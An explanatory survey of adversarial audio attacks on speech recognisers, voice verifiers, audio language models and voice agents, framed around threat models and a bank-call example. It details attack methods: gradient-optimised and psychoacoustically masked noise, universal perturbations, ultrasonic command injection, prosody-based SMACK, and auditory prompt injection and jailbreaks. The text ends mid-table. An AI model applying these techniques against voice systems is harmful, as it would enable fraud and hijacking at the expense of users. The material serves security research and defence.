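# Adversarial audio: hidden noise, natural-sounding speech and the threat models for voice AI

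## What must a threat model for an audio system specify?

Adversarial audio is sound created or altered to make a machine that processes it produce a wrong or harmful result. The machine may be a program that transcribes speech or checks who is speaking, or an AI system that takes instructions by voice. Research on these attacks grew out of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. Many of the best-known attacks add noise too faint for people to notice, while others use speech that sounds ordinary to a listener.

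The danger of an attack depends on what the attacker needs to carry it out. An attack that requires a full copy of the target model and a direct digital feed is of little use against a bank's phone line if the bank keeps its model secret. Security researchers therefore begin with a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and what the attack must conceal. Writing one for an audio system requires some knowledge of how computers represent sound and of the systems that process it.

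### Sound as numbers

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into an electrical signal, and a converter measures that signal at regular intervals. Each measurement is a sample, and the full list of samples is the waveform. Many speech models work with 16,000 samples a second, so a three-second sentence is a list of 48,000 numbers. An attacker can alter a recording x by adding a second list of the same length, the perturbation δ, which produces the recording x + δ.

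Engineers compare the two lists in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale for ratios. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how much stronger the original is than the change:

SNR = 20 × log₁₀ (average amplitude of the original ÷ average amplitude of the change)

Suppose the speech has an average amplitude of 0.1 and the perturbation 0.001. The amplitude ratio is 100, so the SNR is 20 × log₁₀(100) = 40 dB. The SNR falls as the perturbation grows, to 20 dB if the perturbation is ten times larger and 0 dB if it is as strong as the speech.

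However, the size of a change is only loosely tied to what people hear. Flipping the sign of every sample in a recording makes a change twice as large as the original signal, for a signal-to-noise ratio of about −6 dB, yet the recording will usually sound exactly the same. Conversely, a weak hiss can be obvious in a silent pause.

### Four kinds of system

*SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, describes the usual steps by which a speech recogniser turns speech into text. The recogniser filters the audio, cuts it into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds and computes features for each frame. These features are often chosen to imitate the human ear. A neural network then estimates how likely each character is in each frame. For the word "lock", the raw result might be "llo-ockk", and a decoder searches for the most probable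 words behind it. An attacker can target the neural network or exploit differences between how the feature calculation and the human ear process sound.

A speaker verifier checks whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) explains that a customer first enrols by giving several voice samples, which the system condenses into a reference list of numbers. On a later call, the system condenses the new voice in the same way and scores its similarity to the reference. If the score exceeds a threshold, the caller passes. Many systems do not check which words the caller says.

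An audio language model is a language model that takes audio directly as input. Older talking assistants connect a speech recogniser, a text-only language model and a speech synthesiser in series, which *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) and other surveys call a cascade. The difference matters for security because a transcript drops prosody (the pitch, timing, loudness and rhythm of speech). An angry or frightened tone may affect an audio language model directly, but it can affect the language model in a cascade only if it changes the words in the transcript.

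How often it does is less clear. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared several audio language models with cascades built around the same underlying language model. Ultravox behaved almost like its cascade when sorting news stories by topic. Their agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio, another open model, agreed with its cascade much less, at 0.54 on a test of positive and negative reviews. These were ordinary tasks without an attacker, so they don't establish how either model responds to hostile speech. But they suggest that a tester has to measure whether tone affects a model and can't infer it from the model's design.

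A voice agent converses by speech and can also use tools, for example to make a payment. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point where a provisional interpretation becomes stored information, a plan or a request ready to run. Before that point, the agent can still discard a misheard word without consequence. Some agents start preparing an action while the speaker is still talking, which leaves less time for a correction.

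### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

The standard name for a hostile input is an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes adversarial examples as inputs similar to an original that change a model's predictions to suit the attacker. In the most common mathematical version, the size of the change, or perturbation δ, must stay below a fixed limit ε. Its size may be the largest change to any single sample, or the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. A perturbation limited in either way is called norm-bounded.

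A threat model starts with the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. Abdullah and colleagues give the example of a recording of the word "lock". Making a recogniser write "clock" may be easier than making it write "open", but only "open" gets a burglar through a smart door. For language models, *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) also separates robustness, meaning stable behaviour, from safety, meaning behaviour that stays within the rules, so a model that consistently breaks its rules can be robust but unsafe.

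A threat model must also specify who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the model's developers trained it to refuse. In auditory prompt injection, a third party supplies audio that makes the model follow the third party's instructions instead of the user's. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) considers an attacker who controls only the audio data, such as a participant in an online meeting with an AI note-taker. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) assumes an attacker who can only play sounds near a device, with imperfect timing, and treats the user's voice as "the sole root of trust". That assumption is sensible for a personal phone but fails on a bank's public phone line, where the caller may be the attacker.

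A threat model must also specify what the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker has the model's internals and can calculate which changes to the sound will shift the output most. Few real attackers have this access, but white-box tests are useful as a worst case. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, but researchers define the term differently. Some services return a confidence score with each answer, which lets an attacker see whether an attempt came close. Vassilev and colleagues count attacks that use such scores as black-box, while Kamel and colleagues call them grey-box and reserve "black-box" for an attacker who sees only "accept" or "reject". Two papers can therefore report black-box results under different conditions, so a threat model should state exactly what the system returns to the attacker.

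Access is the route by which the sound reaches the system. An attacker working over the line feeds a digital signal directly into the system, without loss. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the sound and a microphone picks it up, along with echo, background noise and distortion from both devices. Phone calls are harder to classify. Kamel and colleagues class them as over the line, whereas Abdullah and colleagues give the telephone network its own category because compression and lost data can destroy a delicate perturbation. The separate category is more useful for anyone protecting a phone service. Of the 18 attacks that Abdullah and colleagues tabulated in 2020, only one had been run over a telephone network.

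A threat model must specify how many tries the attacker gets, which is easy to overlook. If each try has a 2% chance of success and the tries are independent, three tries succeed about 6% of the time and a hundred tries about 87%. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, test some jailbreaks by producing many spoken versions of a request and counting a success if any version works. That is a fair measure of the worst case, but it assumes that nobody cuts the attacker off. Tries cost money and may raise an alarm. In the 2020 table, the papers behind 13 of the 18 attacks gave no number of queries, and the numbers for the other five ranged from 10 to 1,500.

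### Three ways to go unnoticed

Finally, a threat model must state who might be listening and what they may notice. Sound can escape a person's attention in three different ways.

The change may be too faint to hear, or louder sounds may mask it. Most attacks in the literature take this approach. In the 2020 survey's table, 12 of the 18 attacks produce audio that it classes as "clean", typically music or speech with a weak signal inside it.

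The sound may lie outside human hearing, which runs from about 20 Hz to 20 kHz. Microphones can respond to ultrasound, which is above that range, and their hardware can shift an ultrasonic command down into the range the recogniser uses. The attack needs a physical microphone near the attacker and cannot be sent over an ordinary phone line, which does not carry ultrasound.

A listener may also hear the whole sound and find nothing odd, because it resembles everyday speech. A natural-sounding perturbation may audibly change the pace or pitch, but the recording still sounds like an ordinary person saying the same words. The attacker only has to stay within what the listener considers normal speech, which allows much more variation than staying close to one particular recording.

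Abdullah and colleagues also describe a class of attacks in which people hear meaningless noise but a recogniser extracts a command. The attacker assumes that people will notice the noise but neither understand it nor care about it.

Formal definitions of adversarial attacks have been slow to include ordinary-sounding speech. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial attack as a search for a perturbation no larger than ε that leaves the audio "indistinguishable from the original audio sample" to human perception. It lists imperceptibility among the critical elements of a viable attack, and its formula for jailbreaks has the same kind of size limit. Such a limit is practical because a program can check it without human listeners, and it gives mathematicians a well-defined set of inputs to prove things about.

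But the definition assumes there is an original recording. A criminal who records a new sentence, or generates one with speech synthesis, has not perturbed anything, and listeners have nothing to compare it with. The definition also leaves out changes that people can hear but have no reason to question. Feng and colleagues classify these separately as "acoustic-layer" attacks, which vary the accent, emotion, apparent age or speaking style but keep the request the same or nearly the same. Two such recordings differ in almost every sample, so the SNR between them is close to meaningless.

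Even some of the attacks that Wen and colleagues catalogue fit their definition poorly. AdvReverb disguises its perturbation as natural room echo, and SMACK aims for speech that sounds natural. The two halves of the definition can also conflict, since the recording with every sign flipped sounds identical to the original but would fail any strict limit on size. NIST's wording is more careful, describing adversarial examples as "often" imperceptible, which allows for those that are not.

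### An example: a call to the bank

Suppose a bank uses a voice agent on its phone line. Maria, a customer, has enrolled her voice. When someone calls about her account, a speaker verifier compares the caller's voice with hers, and an audio language model then handles the conversation. The agent can read out her balance and send up to £500 to a new payee without staff approval. The bank records all calls, and a fraud analyst listens to some of them the next day.

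One possible attacker calls the bank and pretends to be Maria. Another never calls, but gets a sound to play in Maria's living room while she is on the phone, perhaps through a video on her television.

| | Fraudster on the phone | Sound in Maria's room |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pass as Maria and have the agent send £500 to the fraudster | Change the payee while Maria makes a genuine payment |
| Knowledge | The agent's spoken replies, including whether the caller passed the voice check | Nothing about the model, and no view of its replies |
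| Access | The phone line, with its compression | A loudspeaker, Maria's handset and then the phone line |
| Tries | Three failed calls before the bank locks the account | One call, at a time Maria chooses |
| Listeners | Perhaps the analyst, a day later, with no original to compare | Maria, live, and perhaps the analyst |

The fraudster gains little from faint noise, since a voice that sounds like an ordinary customer's will satisfy the analyst. In the living room, a strange voice naming a new payee would alert Maria immediately, so the attacker has good reason to hide it. The attacker could conceivably use ultrasound there too, because her handset has a microphone. Sometimes there is no attacker, but Maria may be calling in a hurry with a heavy cold, and the bank still needs the verifier to recognise her and the agent to get the amount right.

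The damage also depends on what the agent can access. *Aegis* (2026), a study of attacks on voice agents, compared agents that could read customer records directly with agents that could only send queries to the database. With direct access, attacks on authentication succeeded up to 20.8% of the time and attempts to extract private data up to 27.8%. With query-only access, neither attack succeeded against any model tested, but other misuse, such as abuse of the service's resources, still succeeded about 45% to 71% of the time. The threat model for Maria's bank should therefore list the agent's tools and their limits as well as the attacker's abilities. One such limit is the £500 cap, which applies however the attacker got past the voice check.

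## How do faint and masked noise attacks work?

An attacker with a copy of the target model can use a program to calculate a hidden sound. The program works out how each sample of a recording affects the model's output, changes the samples slightly to bring the output closer to the attacker's goal, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Together, the changes form a noise that means nothing to a person. Researchers had already fooled image classifiers this way, and they kept the rule that the change must be small when they moved on to speech.

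### Forcing a chosen transcript

*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) set the pattern for later work with a white-box attack on Mozilla's version of the speech recogniser DeepSpeech. The attack aims to make any recording x produce any target sentence t. Ideally, it would find the quietest perturbation δ for which the transcript of x + δ is exactly t. But a program cannot search for that directly, because a transcript either matches or doesn't, and a miss doesn't show how to change δ. Carlini and Wagner therefore used a loss, a number that falls smoothly as the target sentence becomes more likely.

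DeepSpeech estimates letters for 50 frames a second, and its options for each frame include a "blank" that stands for no new letter. The decoder merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks, so many sequences of frames can spell the same sentence. The probability of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that spell it.

Suppose a recording has only two frames. In the first, the letter "a" has a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4. In the second, each has 0.5. Three sequences spell "a":

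- "a" twice: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- "a", then a blank: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- a blank, then "a": 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

The total is 0.80. The loss is the negative logarithm of this total, −ln 0.80 ≈ 0.22, and it would reach zero if the recogniser were certain of "a". The program then solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c × loss(x + δ, t), such that dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ

The first term keeps the energy of the noise low, and c sets how much weight the target sentence gets. The loudness limit τ applies to the peak of the noise relative to the peak of the speech, because dB(x) is the level of the loudest single sample. Each time the program found a perturbation that worked, Carlini and Wagner lowered τ and resumed the search, until it found no further solution.

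The attack was tested on 100 recordings with ten wrong target sentences each, and it produced the exact target every time. The perturbation averaged −31 dB, so its peak was about one thirty-fifth of the speech's. At the loud end of a wide range, around −15 dB, the peak was more than a sixth of the speech's. Making the recogniser transcribe nothing was easier and needed less than −45 dB, while making it transcribe classical music as a sentence took about −20 dB.

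In all of these attacks, the altered file went straight into the recogniser. The perturbations stopped working when a loudspeaker played them to a microphone, and a little random noise could also break them. Carlini and Wagner could build versions that survived MP3 compression, but these needed about 15 dB more distortion.

The 100% figure is out of date. Larger recognisers trained on far more speech have replaced DeepSpeech, and its weaknesses are a poor guide to theirs. The method is still in use, though. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) adapts it to a newer model and adds a model of human hearing, which the original attack lacked.

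### Why one loudness limit fits hearing badly

A limit on the loudest sample of the added noise is the same at every moment of a recording. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that this tends to spread a small amount of noise evenly through the recording. A loud vowel may cover that noise, but listeners will hear it in a pause between words.

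The limit is also the same at every pitch, although human hearing is not equally sensitive to all of them. Qin and colleagues use a standard formula for the quietest tone a person can hear in silence, which gives about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz. A 100 Hz tone therefore needs about 25 times the amplitude of a 3,300 Hz tone to be heard. Under a single limit, an attacker must either keep low-frequency noise quieter than necessary or risk high-frequency noise being heard.

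### Hiding noise under louder sounds

Loud sounds make it harder to hear quieter ones at nearby frequencies, an effect called masking. MP3 encoders estimate which parts of a song are masked by the rest, then store those parts less precisely or drop them. In psychoacoustic hiding, an attacker uses the same kind of estimate to decide where to put noise.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, took their hearing thresholds from MP3 coding. They replaced the single loudness limit with a separate one for each moment t and frequency k:

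D(t,k) ≤ H(t,k), where D(t,k) = 20 × log₁₀ (|S(t,k) − M(t,k)| ÷ max |S|)

S is the spectrum of the original recording (its strength at each frequency), and M is the spectrum of the altered one. D is therefore the size of the change in decibels, relative to the strongest component of the original. H is the hearing threshold. During the search, the program makes larger changes where the noise is well below H and no further changes where it already exceeds H.

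Qin and colleagues wrote the threshold into the loss instead. For each frame, their program calculates how far the noise exceeds the threshold at every frequency, counts zero wherever it stays below, and takes the average:

penalty = average over k of max(noise level at k − threshold at k, 0)

For an example using their formulas, suppose a frame contains only a 1,000 Hz tone. The tone has a level of 96 dB, because their scale always assigns that level to the strongest component of a frame. An attacker adds noise at 60 dB, 36 dB weaker than the tone, at one of three frequencies.

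| Frequency of the noise | Threshold under the tone | Noise at 60 dB | Amount over the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 Hz | 51 dB | Audible | 9 dB |
| 1,200 Hz | 80 dB | Masked | 0 dB |
| 3,000 Hz | 43 dB | Audible | 17 dB |

The signal-to-noise ratio is 36 dB in each case, so a single limit would treat all three the same. The hearing threshold differs between them, and an attacker who uses it would choose 1,200 Hz, where the noise could be almost 20 dB stronger and still stay hidden. The example also shows that a tone masks sounds above it better than sounds below it. If the attacker added noise at all three frequencies, the average penalty would be (9 + 0 + 17) ÷ 3 ≈ 8.7 dB. A real frame has 1,025 frequencies, and the program lowers the penalty by moving the noise to frequencies where the speech masks it.

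Qin and colleagues found that the search failed if it began with large, unrestricted noise. Their program therefore first looks for a small perturbation that fools the recogniser, as Carlini and Wagner's did. It then drops the loudness limit and reshapes the noise until it fits under the threshold. They tested 1,000 recordings on Lingvo, a more modern recogniser than DeepSpeech, and got the exact target sentence every time. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered sentences without a mistake. These tests were also digital and white-box.

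Schönherr and colleagues had a harder time keeping strictly within the threshold. They attacked Kaldi, a widely used toolkit, and let the noise exceed the threshold by a tolerance that they varied from 0 to 50 dB. They scored the attack by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the intended text, here the attacker's sentence. After 500 rounds of changes, the error rate was about 2% without any hearing threshold, 11% with a tolerance of 40 dB and 138% with no tolerance. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors, and 138% means that the typical attempt failed. With up to 5,000 rounds, the attack succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts on speech with a tolerance of 40 dB, and in at least 91 of 100 in every setting they tried. The headline success rate of "up to 98%" therefore comes from a setting that allowed noise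 well above the estimated threshold.

They also adjusted the timing of the hidden sentence. A recogniser accepts the same words at many speeds, so their program searched for the version whose sounds best lined up with the original recording. At a tolerance of 20 dB, this cut the error rate from 64% to 36% and reduced the perceptible noise.

Their results show that the signal-to-noise ratio can be a poor guide to how perceptible the noise is. As they tightened the tolerance from 40 to 20 to 0 dB, their own measure of perceptible noise in speech fell from 6.5 to 5.5 to 3.1. But the signal-to-noise ratio of the successful attacks rose from 17.9 to 21.8 dB and then dropped to 19.4 dB, which made the strictest setting look noisier than the middle one. Because the thresholds are estimates, only listener tests can establish whether people fail to notice the noise. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language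 Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* left masking out of its comparisons because simple filters can remove the noise.

### One noise for every recording

These attacks need a new calculation for each recording, which took Carlini and Wagner's program about an hour, so they can't be used on live speech. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because the attacker calculates it once and can then add it to any audio.

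*Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognisers. Whisper writes a transcript piece by piece and stops when it produces a marker that ends the text. The attack is designed to make Whisper produce that marker first, which leaves the transcript empty. A program searched for a single short sound that would make the end marker the most likely first piece of output when placed before any recording in a training set.

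Raina and colleagues calculated a separate 0.64-second sound for each of eight Whisper models and tested it on new recordings. No sample in the sounds exceeds 0.02 on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. With the sound added, the models produced no transcript for 97.8% to 99.7% of the recordings, depending on the model. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The attack failed mostly on long recordings. For one mid-sized model, the recordings where it failed averaged 43 words, compared with 17 where it succeeded. Even when it failed, it removed a good part of the transcript. The same sounds often worked on other collections of speech and when Whisper was translating instead of transcribing.

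An attacker could use this attack to get hate speech past an automatic moderator, or a speaker could use it to keep a private conversation from being transcribed. Its noise is less well hidden than that of the masked attacks. Raina and colleagues call the sound imperceptible because it is short and weak, but they note that it covers all frequencies fairly evenly and would probably sound like static. The speech can do little to mask it because it plays before the speech starts, though a caller who heard it might well mistake it for a bad connection.

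Audio language models have a similar weak point. Most contain an encoder, which turns sound into lists of numbers that the language model processes. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) used only the encoder of Qwen2-Audio to calculate a universal perturbation that could steer the whole model towards answers of their choice. An attacker may therefore need access only to the encoder, particularly where a company has built a private system around a public one.

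### Newer targets

Recent work has extended the small-noise attack beyond finished recordings and transcripts. Speech enhancement systems, such as the noise reduction in a hearing aid or a phone, output sound for a person to hear. In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) added masked noise to a noisy recording so that the "cleaned" version contained different words. They used the hearing threshold to decide where to put the noise and separately capped its total energy.

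The test used 100 pairs of recordings, with Whisper transcribing the output. With moderate limits, the word error rate against the attacker's sentence was 20%, at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 13 dB. A much tighter energy cap raised the ratio to 32 dB, but the attack failed, with an error rate of 117%. It also failed under strict masking with no tolerance. The attack can therefore work on these systems, but the versions that worked well were far from silent.

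Diffusion models, which build the clean speech in many small random steps, were harder to attack. Under the same moderate limits, the error rate was 80%, and the noise was stronger. The randomness provided part of the protection. When Makarov and colleagues removed all limits on the noise, the error rate against a diffusion model was 47%, and it fell to 27% when they fixed the random steps in advance.

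When attacking live speech, the attacker must emit the noise before hearing the words it is meant to disrupt. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that transcribes the first few seconds of speech, uses a language model to predict a likely continuation, and produces three seconds of noise based on both the sound and the text. The attack is untargeted, meaning it is designed only to spoil the transcript. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, it raised the word error rate of the recogniser Wav2Vec 2.0 from 2% to 35.6%. The best earlier live attack reached 12.2% in the same setting.

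The 35.6% error rate assumes no delay between listening and attacking, but the system needs about 0.6 seconds to produce its noise. With delays of half a second or a second, the error rate ranged from 11% to 21%. The text still helped, since the attack beat an otherwise identical version without text in 11 of the 12 settings tested. It is less clear that the benefit comes from predicting the future. When Xie and colleagues replaced the guess with a transcript of the words that actually came next, the error rate in the best setting dropped to 23.5%. An attack with access to the entire recording reached only 17.0%. More information should not weaken an attack, so these comparison methods were probably some way short of the best possible. The noise had almost no effect on a small Whisper model, which works differently from Wav2Vec 2.0.

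Some new attacks use the same mathematics as small-noise attacks but don't keep the noise small. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer questions about videos by changing only the soundtrack. They calculated one perturbation for all videos and tested several objectives, such as distorting the encoder's output or drawing the model's attention away from the picture. With all the objectives combined, the attack made VideoLLaMA2, an open model, give wrong answers to 96% of the questions it had previously answered correctly in one set. The model was almost as confident in its wrong answers as it had been in the right ones.

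Hussain and colleagues describe some of their attacks as having low perceptual distortion. But the 96% attack had a signal-to-noise ratio of about −6 dB on the variant of the measure they used, so the perturbation had roughly twice the amplitude of the soundtrack. The best result above 0 dB was 56%, with noise still about as strong as the original sound. Every perturbation was norm-bounded, meaning that no sample could exceed a fixed ε, but this guarantees faint noise only if ε is small.

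Other researchers openly accept that listeners may hear the noise. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026), which attacks the component that turns speech into discrete units for a language model, aims for harmlessness to the listener "rather than true imperceptibility". It uses masking to keep the recording usable, and compares the remaining noise to that of a typical café or street.

### Ultrasonic commands

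An attack can be completely inaudible without involving faint noise at all. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, took ordinary spoken commands, shifted them above the range of human hearing and played them near a device. The attack depends on an imperfection in microphones. Ideally, a microphone's output is proportional to the sound that reaches it. A real one behaves more like

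output = A × input + B × input²

The squared term creates new frequencies. If the input contains tones at 25,000 Hz and 27,000 Hz, its square contains a tone at the difference, 2,000 Hz, which is within the range of speech. The device then filters out everything above 20,000 Hz, as designed, and keeps the new tone. A whole spoken command can pass through in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on seven speech recognition systems, including Siri and Alexa, across 16 types of device. They started a video call on an iPhone and changed the navigation in an Audi. Range was a serious limitation at first. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023), a survey, puts the longest distance in the original tests at about 1.75 metres, while *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) reports 7.6 metres for a later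 attack with an array of ultrasonic speakers. In *SUAD* (2025), Liu, Zhu and colleagues sent ultrasonic commands through solid surfaces, so they didn't need a clear line to the device. In *Sirens' Whisper* (2026), Ling, Hu and colleagues used ordinary consumer loudspeakers to deliver long spoken requests, including jailbreaks, at frequencies near the upper edge of hearing.

In all of these attacks, the recogniser receives an intelligible command and transcribes it correctly. Training it to resist small noise would therefore not help, and the defence has to come from better microphones or from software that detects traces of an ultrasonic source. If someone used ultrasound in Maria's living room during her call to the bank, she would hear nothing. But her handset would turn the command into audible sound before sending it down the line, so the fraud analyst could hear it on the recording the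 next day.

### What a size limit makes possible

Researchers still assume that the noise must be small, even though this fits human hearing poorly, because the assumption is convenient. They don't have to pay listeners, and a shared limit makes results comparable. Xie and colleagues held every method to the same signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, including plain white noise, which changed the error rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points. The damage from their attack must therefore come from the structure of the noise and not its strength. Comparisons across papers need more care because the measures differ. Suppose a three-second recording has an average amplitude of 0.1 and a peak of 1, and an attacker adds a click one sample long, also with a height of 1. By Carlini and Wagner's measure, the click is at 0 dB, as loud as the speech. Yet its signal-to-noise ratio is about 27 dB, well within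 Xie and colleagues' limit.

Researchers can also use the limit to write a certificate, a guarantee that a model's output does not change within a set of inputs. For a recogniser f and a recording x, it could state that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A limit on perturbation size covers every perturbation within that limit, including ones that no attacker has thought of. A hearing threshold also defines a set of perturbations, but that set is harder to reason about because its shape depends on the recording and changes from moment to moment. An ultrasonic command falls outside both sets because, by the time it reaches the recogniser, it changes the audio as much as a second person speaking in the room would.

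## How can ordinary-sounding speech mislead a recogniser?

An attacker can mislead a speech recogniser by changing how a sentence is spoken, without adding noise or hidden sound. A listener will hear the same words whether the sentence is said quickly or slowly, flatly or with feeling, but the recogniser's transcript may change. If one way of saying the sentence produces the wrong transcript, an attacker can search for it and use it.

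This attacker changes attributes of the speech, such as its rhythm and pitch, instead of individual samples. Such changes are very large by the measures used for noise attacks. Suppose an attacker lengthens one word by 2.5 milliseconds, which nobody would notice, and so delays everything after it by the same amount. A 200 Hz tone repeats every 5 milliseconds, so the delay flips the sign of every sample in the tone, giving a signal-to-noise ratio of about −6 dB. Real differences in delivery are much larger than 2.5 milliseconds. *SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements from three recordings of the sentence "will you tell me why", in which the word "tell" lasted 167 milliseconds in an angry voice and 225 in a sad one.

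In another respect, the attacker has less freedom than one who adds noise. A noise attack on a three-second recording can set each of its 48,000 samples separately. Altering the rhythm or pitch changes thousands of samples together, and the result still has to sound like a person talking.

### How SMACK searches for a delivery

SMACK stands for "Semantically Meaningful Adversarial Audio Attack". Yu and colleagues set three requirements for the speech attribute the attacker changes. It must be inherent, meaning that almost all speech has it, regardless of speaker or wording. Changing it must preserve the content, so that listeners still hear the original words rather than synonyms and, in attacks on speaker recognition, still hear the original speaker. Finally, the result must sound natural, which rules out extremes such as absurdly fast speech. Prosody meets all three requirements and, unlike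 accent, is not specific to one language.

To control the prosody, the attack uses a generative model, a neural network that produces new speech:

x* = G(t₀, x₀, p)

Here t₀ is the text, x₀ is the original recording, and p is a list of numbers that sets the prosody from moment to moment. The model takes the words from t₀ and the general character of the voice from x₀, and the attack changes only p. Each candidate is therefore a new version of the whole sentence, with no separate layer of noise for a filter to remove.

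The attack is black-box, and against a speech recogniser the attacker sees only the final transcript. The program therefore needs a way to measure how close each transcript is to the intended one. Counting changed letters works badly. "Book" is two changes away from both "back" and "ok", but it sounds more like "back". Yu and colleagues combined the letter count with a measure of how similar the speech sounds were, and added an automatic quality rating so that the search would favour natural-sounding speech.

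The search has two stages. A genetic algorithm starts with many versions of p, keeps those with the best scores, and mixes and randomly alters them to make the next generation. It also inserts and deletes numbers, because the best length for p depends on the sentence. Once a candidate scores well enough, the program switches to finer adjustments. It tries K small random changes, u₁ to u_K, and combines them according to their scores:

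direction = (1 ÷ σK) × sum over k of L(p + σuₖ) × uₖ

L is the score and σ sets the size of the changes. The result approximates the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. A white-box attacker could calculate the gradient directly.

When the target is a speaker recogniser, the attacker also sees a confidence score but not the acceptance threshold, so the attacker's program estimates the threshold as it searches. If a voice that scores 0.6 fails and one that scores 0.7 passes, the threshold must lie between those scores.

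### What SMACK achieved

Yu and colleagues took 500 recordings and wrote five target phrases for each by replacing some or all of its words. They counted a success only if the recogniser wrote the exact target. The attack succeeded 84.9% of the time on average across five recognisers: CMU Sphinx, DeepSpeech 2 and commercial services from Google, Microsoft and iFlytek. Success rates ranged from 79.7% for Sphinx to 90.6% for iFlytek. A successful attack took about 1,157 queries on average. On a sample of the same tasks, a 2019 black-box noise attack by Taori and colleagues took 9,620.

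Some targets were harder than others. "Open the door" worked in every test, while a command to transfer a thousand dollars worked in 73.3% of tests. The attack also did better when the original and target phrases shared more speech sounds, especially stressed ones. There were exceptions, such as "Like who", which became "What's wrong" although the two have no similar sounds, but Yu and colleagues accept that a target that sounds very different may be hard to reach. The 84.9% is an average over the phrases they chose, so an attacker who needs one particular sentence could succeed much less often.

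SMACK's altered speech passed as the chosen person 99.2% of the time against two speaker recognition systems. FakeBob, a 2021 noise attack by Chen and colleagues, had almost the same success rate, 99.0%, but needed about twice as many queries (1,766 compared with 848). Both recognition systems were easy targets because they had only five enrolled speakers each and used techniques published in 2000 and 2010. Unlike a voice clone, the altered speech doesn't sound like the victim to human listeners.

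SMACK's advantage was clearer when the audio was played over the air. With a loudspeaker two metres from a phone, it succeeded 30.4% of the time, compared with 4.7% for the attack by Taori and colleagues and 12.8% for FakeBob. Yu and colleagues believe that echo and distortion damage finely tuned samples more than they damage prosody. At that distance, the recognisers transcribed even ordinary clips correctly only 56.7% of the time. The comparison is also rough because Taori and colleagues attack speech recognition and FakeBob attacks speaker recognition, while the SMACK figure doesn't separate the two.

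Yu and colleagues also tested a detector that Yang and colleagues built in 2019. It cuts a recording short and checks whether the transcript of the remaining part still matches the start of the full transcript. With noise attacks it often doesn't, while ordinary speech is much more consistent. The usual measure for such a detector is the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean recording. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The detector reached 0.92 on 100 noise attacks but only 0.534 on 100 SMACK recordings with the same sources and targets. A separate detector for synthetic speech accepted 113 of 120 SMACK recordings as genuine. Neither detector was trained on SMACK recordings, and one that was might do better.

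Finally, 168 people rated the quality of the recordings from 1 to 5. SMACK's averaged 3.58, close to the 3.77 for the originals and far above the 1.89 for the noise attack by Carlini and Wagner. When the listeners wrote down what they heard, they got 4.7% of the words wrong for SMACK and 2.2% for the originals, so they still heard the original sentences. Each of these averages comes from only four clips. The noise attack also dates from 2018 and doesn't use a model of human hearing, so the ratings don't show that SMACK sounds better than carefully masked noise.

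### Speech synthesis and style transfer

SMACK starts from an existing recording, but an attacker does not need one. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, credit Qu and colleagues with the first attack built on text-to-speech synthesis, in 2022. Their attack repeatedly adjusts a speech synthesiser's style settings until the recogniser outputs the attacker's sentence.

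Jin and colleagues use style transfer, which gives a recording the pitch and rhythm of another while keeping its words and the speaker's voice. They imagine an attacker who offers this as a service to people who make online videos. Customers get speech in the style they asked for, but automatic subtitles show false text.

Two versions of the attack were tested on 100 recordings, with DeepSpeech 2 as the target. One version transfers the style and then adds noise. The other searches through the numbers that represent the pitch and rhythm, without adding noise.

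| What the attack changes | Style transfer plus noise | Search through the style |
|---|---|---|
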